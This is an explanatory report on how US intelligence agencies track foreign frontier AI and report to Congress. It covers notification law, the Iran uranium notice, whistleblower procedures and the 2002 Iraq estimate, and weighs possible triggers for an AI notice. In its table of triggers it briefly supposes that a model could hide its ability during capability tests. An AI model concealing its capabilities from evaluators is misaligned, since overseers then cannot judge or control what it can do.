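# How Intelligence Agencies Track Frontier AI and Report It to Legislators

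## How US intelligence agencies are given tasks and report to Congress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Governments have practical reasons to want to know about these systems early. A hostile state can use a model that finds and exploits software flaws to break into power grids and military networks, and defenders need time to fix those flaws. Models that speed up weapons design or scientific research could shift the balance of power between countries. Developers also tend to run their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a government that waits for product launches will usually learn about them late.

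The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyze intelligence, headed by the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their findings go mainly to the President and the executive departments. Some also go to Congress, where the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the agencies. After the intelligence scandals of the 1970s, Congress wrote the basic law on what these committees must be told. Its members were then thinking much more about secret operations than about foreign technology.

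### From a question to an estimate

If officials want to know how close a foreign laboratory is to a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, the question must first be among the government's intelligence priorities. The President sets these priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) turns them into a standing list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the framework as perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence, since officials use it to decide what to collect and how to allocate resources. The governing directive, the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also covers checking afterwards how well the agencies responded to the priorities.

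Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, after the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended a single head for the intelligence agencies. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission, later explained that most members thought the attack could have been prevented if the agencies had talked to each other (House Intelligence Committee, *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*). Under the U.S. Code, the DNI decides what the agencies need to find out, directs who collects it, and resolves conflicts when two users want the same satellite or listening post. However, the President can override these powers, the Secretary of Defense keeps some tasking authority by agreement, and agencies outside the main intelligence budget receive only "advisory" tasking.

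Once they have a requirement, the agencies collect information. The CIA might look for a source inside an AI laboratory, the NSA might try to intercept its communications, and imagery analysts might watch the construction of data centers. Much of the useful material on AI is public, in research papers, job advertisements and the models themselves. Analysts then assess all of it together. The DNI sets the rules for this analysis, which must follow "sound analytic methods and tradecraft" and stay free of political considerations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*.

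An analyst may answer with a short written item for the next morning or brief an official in person. For the largest questions, the National Intelligence Council, a body under the DNI, produces a National Intelligence Estimate. This is the intelligence community's most formal joint written judgment, and it includes confidence levels and dissents. An estimate is slow to produce, but it shows where agencies disagree, which matters for a subject such as AI, where competent analysts can read the same evidence very differently.

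Congress can also learn what the agencies are working on before they have found anything. The U.S. Code provision *Congressional oversight of policy directives and guidance* requires the DNI to report to the intelligence committees on presidential policy documents that assign tasks to the intelligence community, including classified documents and their secret annexes. A presidential directive assigning the agencies to monitor AI would therefore normally reach the committees, but the provision does not cover what the agencies then find.

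### Foreign intelligence and American companies

Agencies would have trouble collecting information to answer the same question about an American laboratory. Their basic charter is *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Ronald Reagan signed and later presidents amended. Its preamble concerns the "capabilities, plans, and intentions of foreign powers, organizations, and persons" and their agents. The order protects "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. Most leading AI developers are such companies.

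The attorney general must approve the procedures for collecting intelligence inside the United States. The order does not itself authorize electronic surveillance of US persons, and an agency with a national security reason to collect on one faces strict approvals and oversight, according to *What Guides the US Intelligence Community* (2016), an explainer from the conservative news site The Daily Signal. So the NSA cannot treat an American AI company as it would a foreign one, regardless of what the company has built.

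Inside the United States, the agencies can still read what a company publishes and accept what it offers them. They can also follow foreign spies who try to steal from it, and will probably learn something about what the spies were after. Congress relied on these routes in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which told the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states. The NSA may work with private companies on this, including on the safety and security of models, but only "on a voluntary basis".

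The same law gave the DNI 60 days to produce a strategy for collecting, analyzing and sharing intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. That strategy, too, concerns *foreign* intelligence, and a proposal in the 2027 authorization bills would define intelligence more narrowly still. The agencies' tools are therefore strongest for laboratories abroad and weakest for American ones, which build most of the leading systems. For information about the American laboratories, the government depends mainly on what the companies are willing or obliged to disclose.

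### The two committees

Press reports of past abuses led both chambers to set up permanent intelligence committees, the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. Both founding resolutions reserve seats for members of the committees that handle defense policy and spending, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The Senate resolution requires one member of each party from each of those committees. This overlap connects the intelligence committees to the people who control the Pentagon's budget, which matters because half of the 18 intelligence agencies and offices belong to the Department of Defense. Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas, chairs the House committee, and Jim Himes, a Democrat from Connecticut, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

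In 1980 Congress repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, an earlier law on the reporting of covert action, and limited such reports to the two new committees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Under section 501 of the *National Security Act of 1947*, headed *General congressional oversight provisions* in the U.S. Code, each chamber sets its own procedures for protecting secrets, in consultation with the DNI. The committees must promptly alert their chamber to any intelligence matter that needs its attention. Members outside the committees still generally have to ask the committees for access. The public sees even less because the committees do most of this work in private.

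The 9/11 commission recommended unifying and strengthening congressional oversight of intelligence, but oversight remains rather scattered. Reports under the 2026 act nearly always go to the intelligence committees. Depending on the subject, they also go to the committees on appropriations, armed services, the judiciary, homeland security or foreign affairs. AI is relevant to all of these fields, so a bill's list of recipients can affect whether, for example, the members who write rules for AI companies see what the agencies know.

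### What the agencies must report

The central duty is in section 502 of the *National Security Act of 1947*, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. The DNI and the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence must keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity" and any "significant intelligence failure". Reports on either must be in writing, with the facts and an explanation of why they matter. The agencies must also provide information about their activities, including the legal basis for them, when either committee asks.

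Officials may give "due regard" to protecting sensitive sources and methods when they report to the committees. This gives them some choice in how and when they disclose information, but section 501 does not let them cite the risk of unauthorized disclosure as legal authority for withholding it. An agency does not need the committees' approval before it starts an activity.

The working rules are in a directive called *Congressional Notification*, which ODNI revised in 2017. Each agency head decides whether an event is reportable, and agencies should decide in favor of notification when they are unsure. After a final decision that an event is reportable, the agency has 14 days to send written notice, and it can give preliminary notice orally. Because the 14 days start at the decision rather than the event, a slow internal review delays the written deadline.

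Under these rules, an agency would probably have to tell the committees if it used a radically new collection technique against a foreign AI laboratory. It would probably also have to tell them if it concluded that a rival government had deceived it about the laboratory's progress, and the deception had significantly affected US policy.

Covert action has stricter rules, set out in section 503 (*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* in the U.S. Code). Covert action means an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Secretly sabotaging a foreign AI project to set back a rival's military would most likely qualify. Spying on the project would not, because the definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

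For each covert action, the President must sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President may put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision. The congressional intelligence committees must receive the finding as soon as possible after approval and before the action begins.

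In what the statute calls "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the President may limit the notice to eight leaders of Congress, known informally as the Gang of Eight. They are the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber, including the Speaker of the House. The President must give them written reasons for the restriction, and within 180 days must either open the finding to all members of the committees or explain again why not. In the meantime, the other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it. The President may also skip prior notice altogether, but must then state the reasons and fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion", for which Congress set no specific number of days.

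Officials sometimes also use Gang of Eight briefings for very sensitive activities besides covert action, though the statute does not mention these. For sensitive collection programs, they brief only the chairs and ranking members of the two committees. These "Gang of Four" briefings have no basis in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, and rest on the consent of the committees' leaders. If the best evidence about a foreign AI program came from one fragile source, those four might be the only members of Congress to hear about the operation behind it.

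### Does a foreign AI advance trigger a notice?

Sections 502 and 503 both concern what the agencies do, and neither names a discovery about a foreign laboratory's progress as something to report. On this reading, if the NSA learned that a foreign laboratory had built a model well ahead of every other, Congress would have no right to prompt notice of it, although it would have a right to prompt notice of a failed operation against the laboratory.

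This reading is open to question because Congress never gave "intelligence activities" an exhaustive definition. Section 501 specifies only that the term includes covert action and financial intelligence activities. One could argue that analysis is itself an intelligence activity, and that keeping the committees "fully" informed of it requires passing on its conclusions.

The agencies' own directive is narrower. Nearly all of its examples of reportable matters concern intelligence work itself, such as major reorganizations, leaks, cost overruns, deaths in the line of duty and misconduct. ODNI also excludes "routine informational briefings", which are the usual channel for news about the world. The directive covers foreign developments indirectly in two places. An agency should report a new collection technique that results from evidence of significant foreign developments, and it should report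 developments that affect intelligence programs if they are likely to concern Congress. A foreign model that could defeat the NSA's own security might well meet the second condition, but one that was only very good at research probably would not. If analysts badly misjudged foreign progress, with real consequences for US policy, the misjudgment would be reportable as an intelligence failure, even though the progress itself was not reportable.

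The U.S. Code makes the DNI responsible for ensuring that national intelligence reaches the President, the departments, the military commanders and "the Senate and House of Representatives and the committees thereof", and says that this intelligence should be timely. This duty plainly covers knowledge about the world, so Congress has some legal claim to such knowledge. But the provision doesn't specify a subject, a triggering event or a deadline. A DNI who mentioned the foreign model at a hearing three months later could still argue that the duty was met.

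The U.S. Code section *Annual reports on worldwide threats* also requires the DNI to report to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February each year. A discovery made in March might not appear in one of these reports until eleven months later.

Other laws support the narrow reading. Congress has passed separate laws when it wanted prompt notice of particular foreign events, such as Iran's enrichment of uranium. Another such law, which Congress repealed in the 2026 act, covered Russia and certain other countries deploying or transferring missile systems hidden in shipping containers. These laws would have had little purpose if section 502 already required such notice. In the 2026 act Congress also revised the NSA's duty to report significant changes in the *quantity* of intelligence it collects on a foreign country, which applies regardless of what the intelligence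 contains. This evidence is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes require the same thing twice.

A foreign AI advance therefore triggers no reporting deadline unless a specific law sets one. The committees might still hear about it within a day, because agencies want good relations with the people who authorize their budgets, and a committee can always ask. But a committee has to know enough to ask, which is difficult when the breakthrough is secret.

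### How Congress creates specific duties

Most of the agencies' specific duties come from the intelligence authorization act, which Congress tries to pass every year and often attaches to the larger defense bill. The act has force because, under the U.S. Code, agencies can spend appropriated funds on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized the funds for that activity, with a few exceptions for emergencies and transfers. Lawmakers also use the act to tell the agencies what information Congress wants.

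Congress can give the agencies instructions in three places. The first is the text of the act, which is binding and public. The second is the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany the bill, which often contain further requests. These have less legal force, but an agency that ignores them will face the same committee the next year. In the 2026 act, Congress gave its explanatory statement the same effect as the statement of a formal House-Senate conference. The third is the classified schedule and annex. The schedule lists the amounts for each agency, and the President may not publicly disclose it except in narrow cases. The committees can put further instructions in the annex. ("Classified annex" also refers to the secret part of a report that an agency sends to Congress.) The public record may therefore understate what Congress has asked the agencies to do about AI.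 An outsider can establish little more than that no public law requires a particular notice.

The duties themselves come in four kinds, and the 2026 act contains examples of each:

| Kind of duty | What sets the date | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time report | Passage of the law | DNI: a National Intelligence Estimate on China's advances in biotechnology | One year |
| Recurring report | The calendar | FBI: numbers of counterintelligence, counterterrorism and cyber cases | 30 days, then every year |
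| Briefing | Passage of the law, or a request | DNI: how agencies help to review foreign attempts to acquire biological data | 90 days |
| Urgent notification | A defined event | FBI: a counterintelligence assessment or investigation of a candidate for, or holder of, federal office | 15 days after it begins |

The choice among these forms of reporting matters more for AI than for most subjects. A one-time estimate can go deep, but AI changes so quickly that the estimate soon starts to go out of date. Recurring reports let readers compare one year with the next, but leave gaps between reports. A briefing is quick and lets members ask questions, but it may leave little on paper for the next committee or for staff who were not in the room. An urgent notification requirement is the only form tied to events, and it is the hardest to draft because someone has to define the trigger in advance. The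 start of an FBI investigation is a clear trigger because it has a date, but it is much less clear on what day an AI system becomes dangerous, or who would be in a position to notice.

Congress can combine different kinds of reporting requirements. For "controlled access programs", a category of especially secret intelligence work, it requires briefings at least twice a year, annual reports, and notice before an agency sets up a new program. The U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* bars agencies from spending money on a new program until they have given that notice. Such penalties are unusual. Under the 2026 act, the CIA loses a new power to bring down drones near its buildings if it fails to send Congress an updated list of protected areas on time. Most of the act's other reporting duties carry no automatic penalty for lateness, so the committees have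 to press agencies for overdue reports themselves.

Reporting duties have grown so numerous that the DNI must also send Congress a yearly report on them, under a section of the U.S. Code titled *Annual report on reporting requirements*. Congress sometimes removes requirements. The 2026 act repealed a 2022 requirement concerning trends in technologies of strategic importance to the United States and ended a series of briefings on next-generation microelectronics for AI.

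## Two existing duties of urgent notice: Iran's uranium and whistleblower complaints

US law requires that Congress be told within 48 hours if the DNI finds that Iran has enriched uranium beyond a certain purity. It also sets deadlines for when an intelligence employee reports serious wrongdoing and wants Congress to know. Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI can learn from both requirements, and from how officials have missed or avoided their deadlines.

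### The 48-hour notice on Iran

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel containing up to about 5 percent uranium-235, and nuclear weapons usually use about 90 percent. Enrichment gets easier as purity rises, so a country that has reached 60 percent has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

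Congress created the Iran notice in section 7413 of the intelligence authorization act for 2024, which became law in December 2023. The original text, in the U.S. Code, required the DNI to send Congress an assessment within 48 hours of judging that Iran had produced or possessed any uranium-235 above 60 percent purity. It also required a notice of "significant enrichment activity", defined as enrichment to a purity "5 percent higher" than in the DNI's previous submission or enrichment of more than 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

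The 60 percent line is clear, but the other two are less clear. "5 percent higher" than 60 could mean 63 percent or 65 percent. The 10-kilogram limit has no minimum purity or time period. Read literally, it could require a notice for fairly routine work, since 200 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium at 5 percent contains 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Congress left some ambiguity in its thresholds even for a substance that inspectors can weigh.

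In section 6711 of the 2026 act, the U.S. Congress added a third trigger, a finding that Iran has "made the decision to produce a nuclear weapon from highly enriched uranium". The Senate passed the act about six months after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, according to The Algemeiner's *US Senate Passes Intel Bill With Key Measures Targeting Iran* (2025). A decision can't be measured the way uranium's purity or weight can. Iran's leader could make it in a private conversation, and the only evidence might be one intercepted call or one human source. Congress has therefore already accepted an urgent duty that depends on a judgment about intentions. This matters for AI because much of the evidence about it will also be indirect.

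The DNI alone decides whether Iran has met any of the triggers. The 48 hours start with that finding, so the time analysts spend arguing beforehand does not count. The DNI may send an existing intelligence product rather than write a new one. The assessment goes to "Congress", a wider audience than the two intelligence committees, though the DNI may withhold details to protect sources and methods. The law does not require publication, and outsiders cannot tell how many notices, if any, Congress has received.

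The public learns more from a recurring report that Congress had required a year earlier. Every 180 days until the end of 2028, the DNI must send ten committees, five in each chamber, an assessment of Iran's nuclear work. It must cover the number and type of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), the stock of uranium in each of five purity bands, any secret facilities, and how long Iran would need to develop and deploy a weapon. The main text must be unclassified, and ODNI must post it online. The report may also include a classified annex and a further annex on sources and methods for the intelligence committees only. ODNI's *2023 Report* (2023), for example, stated that Iran was not then doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. The regular report also gives members a baseline. Without it, a sudden notice about centrifuges or purity levels would mean little to most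 of them.

These reports have been late. Under the statute's schedule, one was due in October 2023 and another in April 2024. In July 2024 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favors a hard line on Iran, accused the Biden administration of defying the law by not submitting them (*Defying U.S. Law, Biden Administration Fails to Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2024). ODNI's *2024 Report* (2024) is dated July 23, less than two weeks after that criticism and more than a year after the previous public version. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2025), which lists reports that Congress has required on the country, notes that most are not public and that its researchers cannot confirm whether the executive branch submitted them.

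Sometimes the agencies do not act on a requirement at all. Congress told the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* records that they had not done so and the agencies had not answered repeated questions about it. The committees ordered them again to set up the group, with a 30-day deadline.

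### How a whistleblower complaint reaches the committees

The Iranian notice depends on the DNI's willingness to make a finding. Congress has a separate procedure for cases where the leadership may be the problem. It runs through the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an official inside ODNI who investigates the agencies' programs and whom only the President can remove. The text in force in spring 2026, which PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2026) reproduces from the U.S. Code, sets out these steps:

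1. An employee of an intelligence agency or of one of its contractors reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. Former employees may do so about events during their time in the job.
2. The employee confirms that he or she intends to take the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the DNI, who has 7 calendar days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, with any comments.
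4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the DNI through the inspector general, and must then get and follow the DNI's directions on how to make contact securely.

A credible complaint should therefore reach the committees within 21 days of the employee's confirmation. Until Congress changed the rule in late 2024, the first 14 days ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives that older rule. The U.S. Code also gives employees a parallel route through the inspectors general of individual agencies. No court can review what the DNI or the inspector general does with a complaint.

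An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency "relating to the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity". It can also be a false statement to Congress about such an activity, a willful withholding of material facts about one, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. In 2019 the procedure broke down in a dispute over whether a complaint met this definition.

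### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, the office of Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, received a complaint from an intelligence employee. White House officials had told the employee about a July 25 phone call in which President Donald Trump allegedly pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to investigate former Vice President Joe Biden, a political rival, and Biden's son. Atkinson saw some signs of political bias in the complainant but found the allegations credible. He sent the complaint to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, on August 26, the last of his 14 days. Maguire's seven days ended on September 2.

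ODNI asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice executive agencies normally treat as binding, whether it had to forward the complaint. On September 3, the office's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that ODNI did not have to. The complaint went to the Justice Department's Criminal Division instead. The department published an unclassified version of the opinion on September 25. It released the full text the next day, 45 days after the complaint arrived, because the government had by then declassified the underlying documents.

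According to the opinion, Atkinson argued that the DNI heads the intelligence community, whose work includes protecting the country against foreign interference in elections. He said a President's request for a foreign government's help in a campaign would relate to that work and could expose the President to pressure from foreign intelligence services. Atkinson also cited an executive order that requires the DNI to assess foreign interference within 45 days of a federal election.

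The Office of Legal Counsel answered that "intelligence activity" means work that the agencies carry out under the DNI's supervision. It reasoned that the President does not belong to the intelligence community and that the call was diplomacy. Even if the DNI were responsible for countering election interference, the office said, the alleged misconduct did not take place in the course of any intelligence activity. To support its definition, the office cited other parts of the National Security Act, including sections 501 and 502, which it read as referring to activities that the US government carries out. This supports the narrow reading of section 502, since a foreign laboratory's progress in AI is not an activity of the US government.

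The Office of Legal Counsel had a reasonable case based on the statute's wording alone. The more serious problem was that the executive branch could stop a complaint from reaching Congress by disputing whether it was an "urgent concern", even though the statute required the inspector general to judge credibility and the DNI to pass on what he received. This complaint concerned the President and also mentioned the attorney general, William Barr, whose own department gave the advice.

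In 2022, Congress changed who decides whether a complaint is urgent and what qualifies as urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains that one question after 2019 was who had the final word. Inspectors general now have sole authority within the executive branch to decide. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement that the activity fall under the DNI's authority and involve classified information. The problem now need only relate to an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government" and be a matter of national security, not merely a difference of opinion about public policy.

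Those changes did not set a deadline for the DNI's directions in step 4. An employee whose complaint the inspector general has rejected may go to the committees only after receiving those directions, so a slow DNI can delay the contact indefinitely. Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would set a deadline. The inspector general would have to provide security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that the whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The deadline would matter most when the complaint concerns the DNI, who would otherwise control how soon the complainant could speak to Congress.

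### An AI trigger on the Iranian model

A version of the Iranian notice for AI might read as follows:

> If the DNI finds that a foreign developer has trained or obtained an AI system that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the DNI shall send the supporting assessment to the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of the finding.

Whether a model "can" break into a well-defended network depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they give it, and what they count as well defended. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, whereas two laboratories that measure the same uranium sample should get nearly the same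 number. Uranium also has natural thresholds, such as the purity that a weapon needs, while AI capability has no agreed scale on which to set one.

Hiding a model is also much easier than hiding an enrichment plant. A plant can still escape notice, and FDD (2023) warned that a few hundred centrifuges at an undeclared site could enrich Iran's existing stock to weapons grade. But uranium leaves traces, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites despite efforts to clean the sites. A finished AI model is a set of files, which its developer can copy to another building or run only for a few trusted users without leaving comparable traces.

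A drafter could choose a trigger that is easier to observe than capability. Each of the options below would produce different errors:

| Trigger | What starts the 48 hours | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An estimate that a developer used more than a set amount of computation | A huge training run that yields a mediocre model | A strong model from a smaller run |
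| Test results | A foreign model passes a specified test | A model whose developer trained it on the test material | A secret model, or one that hides its ability |
| Theft | Evidence that a foreign state has copied an American model | A break-in that yielded only an outdated model | An undetected theft, or progress without any theft |
| Stated confidence | A judgment, at a set level of confidence, that a dangerous capability exists | Analysts who warn too readily after an earlier failure | An early warning based on thin evidence |

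Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks most like enrichment because it is a physical quantity, but analysts would usually have to estimate it from outside. Suppose they count 50,000 chips in a data center, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and believe that a training run lasted 60 days. The total would be about 1.0 × 10^26 operations if the chips worked at 40 percent of capacity, half that at 20 percent, and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50 percent. If the legal threshold were 10^26, whether the DNI had a duty to give notice would depend on a utilization rate that nobody outside the company knows. The chips might also have spent those weeks serving customers, and even an accurate count of training compute would be only a weak guide to what the model can do.

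Tests come closer to what Congress wants to know. They work well for models that foreign companies release, because American testers can run them, but they are of little use for an unreleased model unless an agency has stolen a copy or has a source with access. False notices could also outnumber correct ones, because dangerous models may be rare among the many that deserve a check. Suppose agencies test 20 foreign models in a year and one has the capability in question. If the test detects that capability 80 percent of the time but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other models, it would produce an average of 0.8 correct notices and 1.9 false ones, so about 70 percent of the notices would be wrong. Two or three notices a year would probably not burden the committees much, but the committees might stop taking them seriously after the second false alarm.

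Theft happens at a particular time, so it is a clearer trigger for notice than capability, and US agencies already watch for foreign espionage. But the company usually has the first evidence, and companies do not always notice a theft or want to discuss it. In its report on the 2027 bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee directs counterintelligence officials to collect information from AI developers about intrusions, sabotage and attempts to extract a model's capabilities, but the companies would provide it voluntarily. A proposal to require developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours might fill part of the gap. Drafters would also have to define theft carefully, because a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it many questions through ordinary accounts and training another model on the answers. If every such attempt counted as theft, the notices might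 be constant.

A trigger based on stated confidence has a partial precedent in the third Iranian trigger, the decision to build a weapon. A confidence trigger lets analysts combine satellite images, intercepted messages, published research and human sources, and it can cover a model that no American has had access to. But the officials who owe the notice would also control whether the duty applies. If the law required high confidence, a DNI who preferred not to alarm Congress could leave the judgment at moderate. Confidence also measures how good the evidence is, regardless of how bad the event would be. The committees would probably want to hear about a one-in-five chance that a rival has a model capable of disabling US military networks, and a high-confidence rule would keep that from them.

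Congress could set more than one trigger, as the Iranian law does. A reasonable AI version would automatically require notice of the confirmed theft of a frontier model, because that event is the easiest to recognize. It would also require notice when any one intelligence agency concludes with at least moderate confidence that a foreign developer has a listed capability, even if other agencies disagree, so that a dispute between agencies doesn't delay the warning. The notice could include the dissent. Large training runs would only start an assessment, with a deadline for finishing it. The Iranian law has no such deadline, and without one, officials under a 48-hour rule can take as long as they like to reach the finding that requires notice.

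The Iranian law's moving baseline is also useful for AI, which improves so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon cover ordinary products. A drafter could instead require a new notice when a foreign system clearly exceeds the one in the last notice. This duty would still need an agreed measure of "clearly" and a separate recurring report to record the current level.

### Is a warning about an AI company an "urgent concern"?

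An analyst who thought the DNI was ignoring a dangerous model could try the whistleblower procedure. If the model belongs to a private developer, the complaint would probably fail under the statute's wording, because training a commercial model is not an intelligence activity of the federal government. By the reasoning of the 2019 opinion, other people's conduct does not become an intelligence activity just because the DNI follows the subject. An inspector general could now read the statute more broadly, and the Justice Department could no longer use its own reading to overrule that decision within the executive branch. But the inspector general would still have to connect the complaint to something the government does.

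The connection is much easier to make if the complaint concerns how officials handled the warning. If a supervisor suppressed an assessment of the model, or changed its conclusions for political reasons, that would plausibly be a serious deficiency in the operation of an intelligence activity, since analysis is part of the agencies' work. An official who lied to the committees about what the agencies had collected on the developer could fall under the provision on false statements. In either case the committees would also learn about the model, because the complaint would have to explain what the official had hidden. A disagreement over whether the government should restrict the model would not qualify, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

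Most engineers at AI companies cannot use this route, because the law covers employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors. An engineer whose company sells models to an agency might qualify, but the law also limits what a complaint can be about. The engineer could probably report a fault in the version that the agency uses to analyze intercepted messages, but probably not a dangerous model that the company keeps for its own research.

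The inspector general may also take complaints from "any person", including about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety". But the danger must come from an activity within the DNI's responsibilities, which again excludes most of what a private laboratory does. The seven-day deadline for telling the committees applies to these complaints only if the inspector general reports the problem to the DNI as particularly serious or flagrant.

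## The 2002 Iraq estimate: a secret judgment and its public version

Reporting deadlines do little good if members of Congress do not read the reports, or if the public gets a more confident version. The agencies finished the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, for example, on October 1, 2002, ten days before the Senate voted to authorize war. Few members read it in full, and the public version left out many of the agencies' doubts.

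### Three weeks to write

In the summer of 2002, President George W. Bush's administration was arguing for military action against Iraq, but the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programs. On September 9, Richard Durbin, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked George Tenet for one. Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA and led the intelligence community, since the post of DNI did not yet exist. Durbin also wanted an unclassified summary so that the public could follow the debate. Three more Democrats on the committee, Bob Graham (its chairman), Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin, sent requests over the next eight days. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes in detail what followed.

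Four national intelligence officers, who manage estimates for the National Intelligence Council, assembled a draft largely from older papers. They sent it to the agencies on September 23 and met with the agencies' analysts for one day, September 25. The agency heads approved the text on October 1. An estimate usually takes three to six months. Outside experts usually review the draft, but they did not review this one. The council's vice chairman later said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

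Several analysts thought the rush had hurt the estimate. One at the State Department disagreed with a judgment about Iraqi drones and said he hadn't joined the Air Force's written dissent because the process moved so fast. Two CIA analysts would have worded the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons more carefully. The committee concluded, however, that more time would have fixed only minor inaccuracies, and it faulted the agencies for waiting to write the estimate until senators asked for it. Agencies can work much faster in a crisis. In 1956, when the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France over Suez, they drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour and cleared it within a few hours.

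### What the agencies judged, and who disagreed

According to the estimate, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. It was also developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents".

The best-known disagreement concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought this unlikely, and so did the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The estimate attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies". These four agencies, the ones that weighed all the evidence, were evenly split, so the drafters could reach a majority only by counting the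 NSA and the satellite imagery agency, whose job is to collect intelligence.

The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Only the State Department's bureau disputed that, because it did not see a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build a weapon. Air Force intelligence, which was mainly responsible for analyzing drones, thought the new Iraqi drone was so small that its primary role was probably reconnaissance.

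### What disappeared from the public version

On October 4, Tenet published an unclassified white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Work on it had begun in May, at the request of a White House committee and well before any senator asked for an estimate. In September, officials decided to take the estimate's key judgments, remove the secrets and use the result to open the white paper. The same document would then also serve as the public summary that Congress wanted. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two texts:

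| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | States the same claim as a fact |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no mention of the thin evidence |
| Nuclear weapon this decade | Refers readers to the State Department bureau's alternative view | Omits that view |
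| Aluminum tubes | Names the Energy Department as disagreeing | Mentions that "some" specialists disagree |
| Drone | Includes the Air Force's dissent | Gives the view of "most analysts" and omits the dissent |
| Germ attack on the United States | Discusses it under the conditions in which Iraq might use its weapons | Adds "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the claim that Iraq has such agents |

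The white paper also dropped a sentence that appears in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002): "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

The official in charge of the white paper told Senate staff that he had cut "we" for style. He did not know which agency's name, if any, would be on the paper, and without a named author "we" would have referred to nobody. That does not explain why the paper also left out expressions of doubt. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

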